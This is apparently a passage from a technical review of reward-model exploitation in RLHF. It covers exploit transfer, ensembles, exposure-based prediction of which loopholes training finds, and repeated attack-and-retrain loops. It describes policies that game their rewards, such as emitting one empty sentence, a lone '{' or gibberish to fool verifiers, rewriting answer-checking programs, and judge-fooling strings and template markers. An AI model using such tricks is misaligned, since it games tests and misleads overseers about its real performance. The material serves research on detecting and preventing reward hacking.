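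| Required rise in score | Problems with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Any rise | 16.8% |
| More than 0.01 | 15.0% |
| More than 0.02 | 14.0% |
| More than 0.05 | 8.4% |
| More than 0.10 | 3.7% |
| More than 0.20 | 2.8% |

A second process reward model had hundreds of exploits under the loosest rule, but none raised its score by more than 0.005, so requiring a rise of 0.01 would have excluded them all. A raw count of exploits can also overstate the evidence, because variants of the same solution are not independent. The first reward model's 44 exploits came from only 18 problems.

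### What to report

A reported success rate is hard to interpret without the following details:

- The check, including the definition of a bad output and whether the search had access to the check. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends reporting precision and recall on outputs that people have labeled. These should include attacked outputs, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that a judge has the same error rates on different models' outputs.
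- Blinding, meaning whether raters knew which method had produced an output or how the target had scored it. For a judge, the report should say whether it compared each pair in both orders.
- Agreement between raters, how often they declared a tie, and their accuracy on outputs of known quality.
- The threshold, which the developer should fix before seeing the results. Shihab and Afrin recommend giving the rate at several thresholds, along with the median and largest rise in score. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole problems, because outputs for the same problem are related.
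- The baseline, meaning the success rate for outputs that nobody attacked, with the same check, threshold and number of attempts per prompt. If an attack succeeds on 20% of prompts and ordinary samples "succeed" on 15%, the attack accounts for only 5 points.

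## Whether an exploit carries over to other reward models

An exploit found on one reward model may also work on another. If exploits transfer easily, anyone can find them on a public reward model and use them against a private one. Easy transfer also makes it less effective to average the scores of several reward models or to use a second model to catch the first one's mistakes, because both defenses work only to the extent that the models make different errors.

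### How correlated errors limit an ensemble

Define a reward model's error as its score minus true quality, on a scale where each model's errors have variance 1. If the errors of any two models have correlation r, each error is the sum of a shared part with variance r and an individual part with variance 1 − r. Averaging m models leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by m. The variance of the average error is therefore

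r + (1 − r)/m

When five models' errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6, the variance of their average error is 0.6 + 0.4/5 = 0.68 times a single model's. The standard deviation is therefore √0.68, or 82%, of a single model's. Adding more models can't reduce it below √0.6, or 77%. If the errors were uncorrelated, averaging five models would reduce it to 45%.

An ensemble like this does little to stop a search. With normally distributed errors, the largest error among 100 responses averages 2.5 standard deviations on a single model. An attacker would find an equally large error in the five-model average by sampling about 500 responses. If the errors were uncorrelated across models, the attacker would need tens of millions of responses.

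The correlation also affects how well an exploit transfers. Suppose the target overrates a response by 3 standard deviations. Another model then overrates it by 3r on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). The table shows how often that model would rank the bad response above a good one that it scores correctly:

| Correlation r | Bad response is 0.5 worse | Bad response is 2 worse |
|---|---|---|
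| 0 | 31% | 2% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 95% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 95% |

The row for r = 0 also gives the rate for bad responses that nobody optimized. Transfer between the same two models can therefore be almost complete or fairly low, depending on how bad an output has to be to count. These figures assume that one correlation describes all errors, but two models whose errors are mostly unrelated can still fully share a particular flaw.

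Measuring r requires knowing true quality, and using a noisy substitute inflates the estimate. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in the quality measure enters every model's estimated error and looks like a shared mistake. If the true correlation is 0.2 and the measure adds independent noise with variance 0.5, the estimated correlation is (0.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.47. When they measured errors against a held-out reward model, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, some of which may come from the held-out model's own errors.

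### Where shared errors come from

Reward models trained on the same preference data learn the same labeling mistakes. Reward models that different developers train on separate data can also share errors if the same language model labeled both sets of comparisons.

Reward models can also inherit preferences from the pretrained model they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the two bases with identical data and settings. The probabilities that the underlying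 language models gave to these words also differed in the same way. An attacker who knows which public model a private reward model was built on could therefore exploit such a preference.

Models that differ only in their random seed share all of these sources, and they disagree mainly about text unlike their training data.

Choosing a more accurate second model does not necessarily help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models both answered a question wrongly, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* likewise found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies.

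Changing the type of scorer may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster alternative for grading against a rubric. The LLM judges repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The paper does not establish the cause, which may be shared training or disagreement among the human raters. In the second case, some of the apparent errors are problems with the labels.

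### Two early studies of ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model and on the same data, changing only the seed. A larger gold reward model supplied the labels, and in some experiments the team reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

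In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the minimum and the penalized mean showed no over-optimization. The plain mean did over-optimize when the labels were noisy, since one model's large error can raise the average. All three methods ended with a higher gold score than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalized mean also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced final quality.

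Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different seeds, so each was also trained on a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data.

To measure how far scores carried over, the team had one reward model choose the best of 64 summaries or 32 assistant replies, and had the others score its choice. For the reward models with 3 billion parameters, the published averages give these figures:

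| | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining run |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the score gain that carried over, summaries | 89% | 76% |
| Share of the score gain that carried over, replies | 89% | 81% |
| Both models chose the same summary | 43% | 26% |
| Both models chose the same reply | 47% | 35% |

Much of the gain that carried over was presumably a real improvement in quality that all the models rewarded, so these percentages are not exploit transfer rates. They show that models from the same pretraining run agree more with each other than with models from other runs. A second model from the same run would therefore miss more of the first one's errors than a model from a different run would.

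Ensembles from different pretraining runs also chose better summaries, which beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for single models. The evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have inflated all three win rates. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, detected more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

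Some exploits caused every reward model in the ensemble to overrate outputs. After training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of assistant replies were formatted as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data, and summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the reward models erred in the same direction when extrapolating far from the training data.

The difference in labels may explain much of the contrast between the two studies. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the reversals did not favor any particular kind of answer. But human labelers can consistently favor a feature such as length, and all the models will learn that preference.

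### Later ensembles

Using evaluators from different developers has not eliminated exploits. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy was trained to solve school mathematics problems, and four language models from different families, including the policy itself, estimated whether each solution was correct. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Averaging logarithms heavily penalizes a solution that any one evaluator firmly rejects, so the policy probably found wrong solutions that several of them accepted.

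More elaborate ways of combining scores have also made little difference. Afrin and Shihab had five evaluators score 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing the solution with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single evaluator. Taking the minimum score, weighting by estimated errors or penalizing disagreement gave at most 10.8%, while a perfect selector would have reached 37%. The ensemble's main benefit was a less inflated score for the chosen solution. The policy that generated the solutions was very weak, so these results may not apply to stronger ones.

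*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how quickly averaging reward models from separate training runs reduces reward hacking. However, the formula above implies that averaging removes only the errors that vary between runs.

### Why transfer results seem to conflict

Exploits based on a widely shared preference tend to transfer. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to write preambles, which are instructions placed before a request, so that other language models' answers would score highly with one judge. Three other judges also gave these answers the highest scores, and people rarely noticed anything odd about them. Some of the answers may have been better, so only an independent check of their quality could show how much of the result was a transferred exploit.

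Exploits based on how a model processes its input carry over less consistently. Li and colleagues tested strings found on general-purpose judges on specialized ones. On three of four datasets, at least one string fooled the Llama-based Omni-Judge on 96% to 99.8% of questions. None of these strings fooled General-Verifier on more than 4% of questions. Many of the strings that worked on Omni-Judge contained special symbols or markers from chat templates, the fixed formats that separate a conversation into turns. In a separate test, removing strings with such markers, or with words such as "answer", cut the success rate on Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%. On a Qwen judge, the same filter lowered the rate only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary phrases such as "Okay," also fooled it.

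Process reward models differ in similar ways. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) paired solutions with unrelated questions. Scores from a Skywork reward model usually fell by about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from a Qwen model hardly changed. When the team searched for token strings on each model separately, 100 tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions from 0.24 to 0.95 on a small Skywork model. On a larger model from the same series, the largest rise was from 0.29 to 0.35. A weakness in one model can therefore be absent from another in the same series, or at least harder to find with the same search.

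Transfer also depends on the search method. Adv-RM's attacks transferred poorly partly because its reward favored outputs that another reward model scored low. Zhang and colleagues found different gibberish patterns for their Llama and Qwen targets but did not test either target's patterns on the other, so the patterns might still transfer.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from how large a rise in score must be to count as transfer. Shihab and Afrin report that nearly all padding exploits transferred between two process reward models, but they counted any rise. One model's score never rose by more than 0.005, so even a low threshold would probably have left no transfer to that model.

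### How to test for transfer

A developer can test an exploit as follows:

1. Collect outputs that an independent check has confirmed as bad, each paired with a better answer to the same prompt. Fix the definition of success before scoring them on other models.
2. Choose reward models whose base model, preference data and labelers are known. Leave out any model whose scores helped to find the exploit.
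3. Confirm that the software reads each model's scores correctly by scoring some obviously good and bad answers. Shihab and Afrin had to discard their results for one model because their software misread its output and recorded only zeros, which looked like perfect robustness.
4. Score the saved pairs on every model. Count how often the bad answer wins, and measure its lead in standard deviations of that model's scores for ordinary responses, since raw scores are not comparable.
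5. Produce the exploit again on new prompts, and repeat the scoring. This separates a general weakness from a quirk of the original texts.
6. Score everything again under a different chat template, and with any special markers removed.
7. Put ordinary outputs through the same steps, including pairs that the target misordered without any attack.

The choice of models in step 2 can help to identify the cause:

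| What the other model shares with the target | Likely cause if the exploit transfers |
|---|---|
| Everything except the random seed | Any of the shared sources |
| Base model only | Pretraining |
| Preference data only | The data or the labelers |
| Neither | A widespread bias, or a common labeling model |

If an exploit disappears when only the training seed changes, it was probably an accident of one training run, and an ensemble of reward models trained with different seeds should protect against it.

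The prompt template can determine whether an exploit works. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one opener fooled General-Verifier on 87% of AIME problems. Li and colleagues tried the same set of openers on a judge of that name, also on AIME problems, and none worked. A difference in prompt format is one possible explanation.

A transfer rate is easy to misread without comparing it to the ordinary outputs in step 7. Li and colleagues also took strings found on a small Llama judge and tried them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model that rates answers from 1 to 5. With the strings, 80.9% of bad answers received at least a 4, but so did 37.7% of bad answers without them. The strings therefore added 43 percentage points, about half of the 80.9%. Both models were built on Llama, so the test does not show whether the strings would work on an unrelated model.

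Even if an exploit fails to transfer to another reward model, the developer should attack that model directly before relying on it. On the MATH dataset, none of the transferred strings fooled General-Verifier, but strings that imitated a prompt template fooled it on 32% of the questions.

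## Which weaknesses training will exploit

An exploit can work on the target reward model and several others and still do no harm in training, because a policy learns only from outputs it generates. To predict which weaknesses training will exploit, a developer needs to know which patterns the reward model overrates, how often the policy generates each one, and how strongly the optimizer reinforces it.

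### Three tests of process reward models

Tiwari and colleagues tested process reward models for mathematics using edited solutions, optimized tokens and reinforcement learning. The Skywork models they tested estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the last step's score is used as the score for the whole solution. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the lowest step score is used instead.

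GPT-4o made eight kinds of edit. Four kept the reasoning intact, for example by rephrasing it or adding words, and changed the average score by at most 0.04. The other four should have lowered the score sharply. Adding a false assumption cut Qwen's average score by 0.78 but Skywork's by 0.15, and changing the numbers in the question cut Qwen's by 0.85 and Skywork's by 0.45. The contrast between the two models on solutions paired with the wrong question is less certain than the paper's text suggests, because its summary table shows average drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

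For the token test, the team optimized up to 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME contest, then tried them on eight solutions from 2025. The tokens raised the average score on the new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924 for the small Skywork model. For Qwen, the average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step protects Qwen, since raising one step's score doesn't help if another step scores badly.

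When the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against Qwen with GRPO, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score was perfect. Neither the token search nor the eight edits could have found this exploit, because they all left the flawed solution in place. A developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that Qwen was the safer choice for training.

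Training against the small Skywork model raised the reward from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%, or about one problem in 30. To measure how much of the gain came from style, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to the 2025 problems without changing their mathematics:

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
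| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rephrasing removed 43% of that gain (0.169). The remaining 57% does not indicate better reasoning, because the policy still solved almost nothing. The team did not rephrase solutions from before training as a control, though similar edits had lowered the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average.

These experiments are small. Each token test used eight solutions, and the training runs used only one small policy. The contest problems were also far too hard for that policy, so it rarely wrote a correct solution that could compete with an exploit.

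### A verifier that failed probes but survived training

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the opposite mismatch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics with a two-stage verifier, in which fixed rules checked each answer and a language model reviewed the ones the rules rejected. They also tested the language models with 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems.

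One of these models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, accepted 23.6% of fake answers made of empty symbols and 20.8% of gibberish answers, yet the policy exploited neither weakness. The team then fine-tuned this model to verify answers, which raised average recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and precision from 0.68 to 0.73. After about 450 training iterations, a policy learned to exploit the more accurate version by submitting a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

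The probe results do not explain the difference well. The fine-tuned version accepted empty symbols only slightly more often (29.5%) and gibberish about half as often (10.6%). Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit the original model, but a policy of the same kind exploited the fine-tuned one.

In another case, a low failure rate did carry over to training. The verifier xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without reasoning first, accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers in each of the six main categories. When it was used to train a policy, its reward stayed within 0.004 of what GPT-4o would have given.

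### Exposure

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) proposes that training exploits the pattern that earns rewards fastest at the start. A pattern's propensity is how often the policy produces it before training. Its exposure is its propensity multiplied by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of samples per step gives the expected number of rewarded samples per step that show the pattern.

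Suppose a run draws 256 samples per step. The policy writes one pattern in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, which gives 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 rewarded samples per step. The policy writes a second pattern in 1% of samples, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, which gives 2.3. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher rate.

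To test this, Lyu and colleagues used 14 patterns. Thirteen came from Huang and colleagues, and the last, openers such as "Thought process:", came from Zhao and colleagues. Lyu's team measured how often each of seven judges accepted one fixed string per pattern on 471 problems. They estimated propensity from 4,000 samples of the starting policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the unmodified policy matched any of these patterns, so even a judge that accepted them all would reward about 0.03 samples per step. The team therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by these patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The shares rotated across three versions of the policy, so every pattern appeared once at each share, whatever its acceptance rate.

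The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. The team counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. Further runs tested predictions that the team had recorded before training. Six used policies with only two planted patterns, chosen so that exposure disagreed with either the acceptance rate or the propensity. In another four, software rejected one pattern outright, as a patch would. The table shows how often each measure named the first pattern that the policy exploited:

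| Measure | Main runs (12) | Two planted patterns (6) | One pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Acceptance rate was much better at predicting which patterns the policy would exploit than which it would exploit first. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranked the exploited one higher 97.4% of the time and acceptance rate did so 93.7% of the time. The judge's ordinary accuracy did so only 37.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. A developer who can test only the judge can therefore use acceptance rate to list the patterns likely to be exploited, but it is a poor predictor of which will be exploited first.

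The experiments also help explain the puzzle about the two verifiers. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version accepted the string "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on only 13%. The averages for empty symbols had hidden this gap. When they trained the same three starting policies against each verifier, all three exploited the fine-tuned version and one exploited the original. Across patterns, a string's acceptance rate differed from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points, so a developer should test the strings the policy actually writes.

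Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, policies had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded samples of a pattern before it counted as exploited. The fitted formula is

step ≈ 281 / (rewarded samples per step)^1.03

This predicts exploitation at steps 89 and 119 for the two patterns in the example. In the six runs with two planted patterns, exploitation came earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. In the main runs, no pattern that began with fewer than 1.92 rewarded samples per step led to exploitation within 300 steps. On hard problems, exploitation occurred in 12 of the 13 runs whose planted pattern began above that level and in none of the eight whose pattern began below it.

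### Hard prompts and later takeovers

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, seven policies exploited the judge on hard problems and none did on easy ones.

GRPO explains much of this, because it compares each reward with the rest of the group. If a judge accepts a share q of eight responses, each accepted response has an advantage of

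√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

If an empty answer is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, its advantage is 2.47. If the judge also accepts five correct answers, that advantage falls to 0.54. In the actual runs, an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems as on easy ones. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

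Training reinforces a pattern only if the judge accepts it more often than the group's average response. This is why exposure failed in one of the four runs with a blocked pattern. The predicted winner, a fake system message, had a 30% acceptance rate, but the judge accepted 26% of the policy's ordinary outputs, so the message earned little advantage.

The same comparison explains why one exploit can replace another. In the example, the first pattern soon fills most groups, and the average acceptance rate rises toward 60%. More copies of that pattern then gain almost nothing, while the pattern with a 90% acceptance rate still earns an advantage if the policy keeps writing it. Four of the runs with two planted patterns had this structure. In three of them, the pattern with the higher acceptance rate took over, rising 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first pattern did. In the fourth, the pattern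 with the higher acceptance rate had already disappeared from the outputs.

When the team blocked the exploit that had spread first in an earlier run, another began to spread only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had.

The evidence comes from short runs with one small policy on math problems with integer answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. The planted strings were fixed, whereas a policy that develops an exploit by itself may vary the wording or find a pattern outside the 14. Three control runs without planted strings produced no exploitation, so the study provides little evidence about how an exploit grows from almost nothing over a much longer run.

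### Where propensity comes from

A loophole's existence is often not enough for training to exploit it. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless they were explicitly prompted to look for them.

A small share of cheating examples in the fine-tuning data can change this. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles and could also rewrite the puzzle or the program that checked their answers. When reinforcement learning started directly from the public models, two of eight learned to cheat. The team then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which cheated. When reinforcement learning followed this fine-tuning, two models that had not learned to cheat before reached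 cheating rates of 80% to 90%, though Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat.

The examples affected how the models cheated as well as how often. One fine-tuned 7B model rewrote the checking program in nearly every case, while a 3B model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the puzzle's target number. A developer should therefore measure the propensity to cheat on the exact version of the policy that will enter reinforcement learning, after any fine-tuning.

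A pattern can also spread because it tends to accompany good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a fixed bonus to a judge's score whenever a response contained a chosen feature. They tried four features on two tasks, and the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It never adopted blessing phrases in the instruction-following task or a special format in health answers, probably because it wrote them too rarely.

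On the instruction task, the policy began exploiting favored words at step 116, a special format at step 301 and praise of its own answer at step 478. Over the first 60 steps, the odds ratios between these features and a good answer were 1.09, 0.86 and 0.53, respectively, so the policy exploited features with higher ratios earlier. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers than in poor ones. The task reward helps to spread a feature like this, an effect that exposure at the start does not capture. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on only six runs across the two tasks.

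Training settings also affect how quickly a policy learns to cheat. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 coding runs and found that a policy that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach cheating in half its outputs than one that cheated less. The timing also depended on the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of samples per prompt. These findings are consistent with the results on exposure, which compared patterns within a single run, where these settings are the same for every pattern.

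Placing easy prompts first made cheating start earlier, perhaps because it grouped the hard prompts late in training, where few correct answers competed with the exploit. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the median onset of cheating in a 4-billion-parameter model, with a typical error of 11.3%. Prompt orders chosen with the simulator delayed cheating by 96.6% on average. The method needs earlier runs in the same environment, so it cannot replace a first audit.

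### Early signs in the policy

A developer can also look for warning signs during training, before exploits become common. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems with flawed tests. They gave each saved version of the model some programs that passed these tests but failed complete ones, and asked it whether each program solved the problem, whether the flawed tests would accept it and how it might get past them.

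The share of programs for which the model gave strong answers to all three questions passed 35% near step 124. Sustained cheating began about 40 steps later, at 25% of outputs. The warning was most useful when cheating was still below 5%. Twenty steps after that, versions with high scores on the questions cheated 37% of the time, compared with 5% for those with low scores. The team chose the 35% mark to describe these runs, though nearby values gave the same order. All three loopholes were known beforehand, and the method may work less well for unidentified ones.

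EleutherAI tried to directly estimate how often a model produces rare exploits. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits and started the original model's reasoning with the opening words of the copy's. They weighted each exploit by how likely the original model was to write that opening itself. Early in training, the estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of the exploits came from reasoning with no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", so openings that expressed an intention to cheat did not reflect how the model usually arrived at exploits.

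The trend in these estimates was more useful than their level. After two or three checkpoints, the trend perfectly separated six cases in which exploits later became common from ten in which they did not. But the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on exploits in place of reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten cases without common exploits came from models trained on unrelated data, which made the prediction much easier.

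### Ranking a list of known exploits

A developer who has a list of confirmed exploits and an accept-or-reject judge can rank them as follows:

1. Write each exploit in the exact form that the policy would produce, and build a detector for it. Check the detector on ordinary answers so that it doesn't count honest attempts.
2. Measure how often the judge accepts each exploit, using the prompts, template and settings planned for training.
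3. Sample the starting policy on those prompts and count each exploit. If one never appears in n samples, its propensity is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.
4. Measure the judge's average acceptance rate on the policy's ordinary outputs, separately for hard and easy prompts.
5. Calculate the exposure, then adjust it for the average acceptance rate.

For the adjustment, Lyu and colleagues use

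propensity × (acceptance − average acceptance) / √(average acceptance × (1 − average acceptance))

This score also named the first exploited pattern in all 12 main runs. The table applies it to invented figures for a judge that accepts 20% of ordinary outputs, with 256 samples per step and 4,000 samples for measuring propensity:

| Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance | Rewarded samples per step | Adjusted score | Action |
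|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare opener | 2% | 60% | 3.1 | 0.020 | Fix before training |
| Claim to be correct | 1% | 90% | 2.3 | 0.018 | Fix at the same time, as the likely successor |
| Restated question | 10% | 22% | 5.6 | 0.005 | Monitor |
| String found with gradients | Below 0.075% | 100% | Below 0.19 | Below 0.0015 | Measure again after any fine-tuning |

Restating the question would be the most urgent weakness if urgency depended only on how often the policy writes each output, but the judge accepts a restated question barely more often than an ordinary answer. The judge accepts the string found with gradients every time, but that string is the least urgent weakness because the policy has not been seen to write it.

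The figure of 1.92 rewarded samples per step should not be used as a general safety limit. If exploitation requires a roughly fixed number of rewarded samples, a run ten times as long could reach that number with about a tenth as many per step. Larger batches also raise the number of rewarded samples per step.

Most reward models return a score instead of accepting or rejecting a response. For these models, the natural substitute for the adjusted score is the exploit's average advantage over other responses to the same prompt, multiplied by its propensity. Lyu and colleagues tested only judges that accept or reject, so this substitute still needs to be tested.

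A short training run against the frozen target is a useful check on the ranking. The developer should read the outputs as well as run the detectors, because a list of known exploits can omit the one that matters, such as the empty sentence that Tiwari and colleagues found only by training. After each fix, the developer should measure propensity and acceptance again, because the next exploit may take the place of the one that was blocked.

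## Repeating attack and retraining

A retrained reward model may have weaknesses of its own, so it makes sense to attack it again. Bukharin and colleagues found that their attack stopped working after only two rounds. Other teams have repeated the process for more rounds, or trained the attacker and the reward model at the same time, and some of their results are less reassuring.

The loop is a game in which the attacker gains when a bad output outscores a good one, and the scorer gains when it ranks them correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes APO, a method that turns alignment training into such a game, with alternating updates to the language model and the reward model. The game has settled when neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, which is called a Nash equilibrium.

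### A case with two exploits

Suppose good answers score 1 and only two tricks let bad answers score higher. Trick A raises a bad answer's score to 4 and trick B raises it to 3. In each round, the attacker finds the highest-scoring trick that still works. The developer then trains a new scorer from scratch on the original comparisons plus some of what the attacker has found. The new scorer gives 0 to bad answers that use any trick in that data.

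| Round | Latest finds only: A, B | Attacker finds | All finds kept: A, B | Attacker finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | A | 4, 3 | A |
| 2 | 0, 3 | B | 0, 3 | B |
| 3 | 4, 0 | A | 0, 0 | Nothing |
| 4 | 0, 3 | B | | |

A scorer retrained on only the latest finds alternates between the two weaknesses forever, because the original comparisons cover neither. If it is retrained on all the finds, the search ends in round 3. Kiela and colleagues warned that the same cycle can occur when people write the attacks. In game theory, responding to all of an opponent's past moves instead of only the latest is called fictitious play. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) does this by drawing half of its critic's training prompts from a store of all the policy's past outputs.

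After retraining, a policy can relearn an old exploit faster than it first learned it. Beigi and colleagues took a policy that had learned to cheat on programming problems with flawed tests and trained it on a correct reward for 80 steps, which cut cheating to 3%. When they restored the flawed reward, cheating reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

### What keeps the loop from ending

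The search ended in round 3 because there were only two tricks to find. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) retrained a reward model on exploits that a policy had found, pairing each with a preferred response to the same prompt. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one. A policy trained against it still over-optimized, mostly through different exploits. The result doesn't show whether retraining created these exploits or whether they already existed and the first policy didn't need them.

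A repair can also be too narrow. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated 100 rounds in which a model looked for loopholes in rules and the software patched them. Loopholes accumulated because many patches ruled out a particular wording but left the underlying mechanism intact. A reward model retrained on a thousand copies of one phrase could fail the same way.

Limited capacity causes a different problem. Suppose the scorer can learn to block A or B, but not both. Whichever it blocks, the attacker uses the other, so no single scorer is an equilibrium. There is an equilibrium if the developer keeps both versions and picks one at random for each prompt. When the trick works, A beats a good answer by 3 points and B by 2. If the developer uses the version that blocks A 60% of the time, and we count a blocked trick as zero, the average gains are

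- trick A: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2
- trick B: 0.6 × 2 = 1.2

The attacker can't gain by switching. At this equilibrium it uses A 40% of the time, and the scorer still wrongly rates the bad answer higher in 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52% of attacks.

*COvolve* (2026) computes mixtures of this kind for a population of policies, choosing the weights that give the best worst-case result across all the environments generated so far. For the two scorers here, taking the lower score would be better than choosing a scorer at random, since each gives a low score to a different trick. However, a good answer would also score low whenever either scorer underrated it.

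Finally, the loop can seem to be finished because the attacker has stopped trying new kinds of attack. *CoDeL* (2026) trains AI agents to resist instructions hidden in the material they read. Against a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, and the defender learned little from later rounds. When the attacker kept learning too, the rate took ten rounds to fall from 29.4% to 3.2%. Even an attacker that learns throughout may leave gaps. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) alternately trained a Go program and an adversary over several rounds, then trained a new adversary that exploited the final program.

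### What the theory guarantees

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, proved that one version of the game has an equilibrium. A generator rewrites a correct step of a mathematical solution, trying to make it wrong without being caught, and a process reward model accepts or rejects the result. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Scorer accepts | Scorer rejects |
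|---|---|---|
| Step is wrong | Generator +1, scorer −1 | Generator 0, scorer +1 |
| Step is correct | Generator −1, scorer +1 | Generator −1, scorer −1 |

Each player's payoff also includes a small penalty for moving away from its starting model and a small bonus for varied choices. Steps have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and the payoffs change smoothly with the probability of each. By a standard theorem, the game therefore has at least one equilibrium, possibly one in which the players choose at random.

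The theorem doesn't imply that training will reach the equilibrium. It also applies to rock-paper-scissors, where players who always respond to the last move keep cycling through the three moves. Juneja and colleagues point out that there may be no single setting of a network's weights that corresponds to the equilibrium, and they don't claim to have found it.

They do offer a second theorem, that a suitable optimizer converges quickly. Their argument relies on each player's payoff curving downward in that player's own strategy, which does not guarantee convergence in general. Suppose two players choose numbers x and y and receive 2xy − x²/2 and 2xy − y²/2. Both payoffs curve downward in this way, and x = y = 0 is an equilibrium. But if both players start at 1, each does best by moving to 2, then to 4, and so on, away from the equilibrium.

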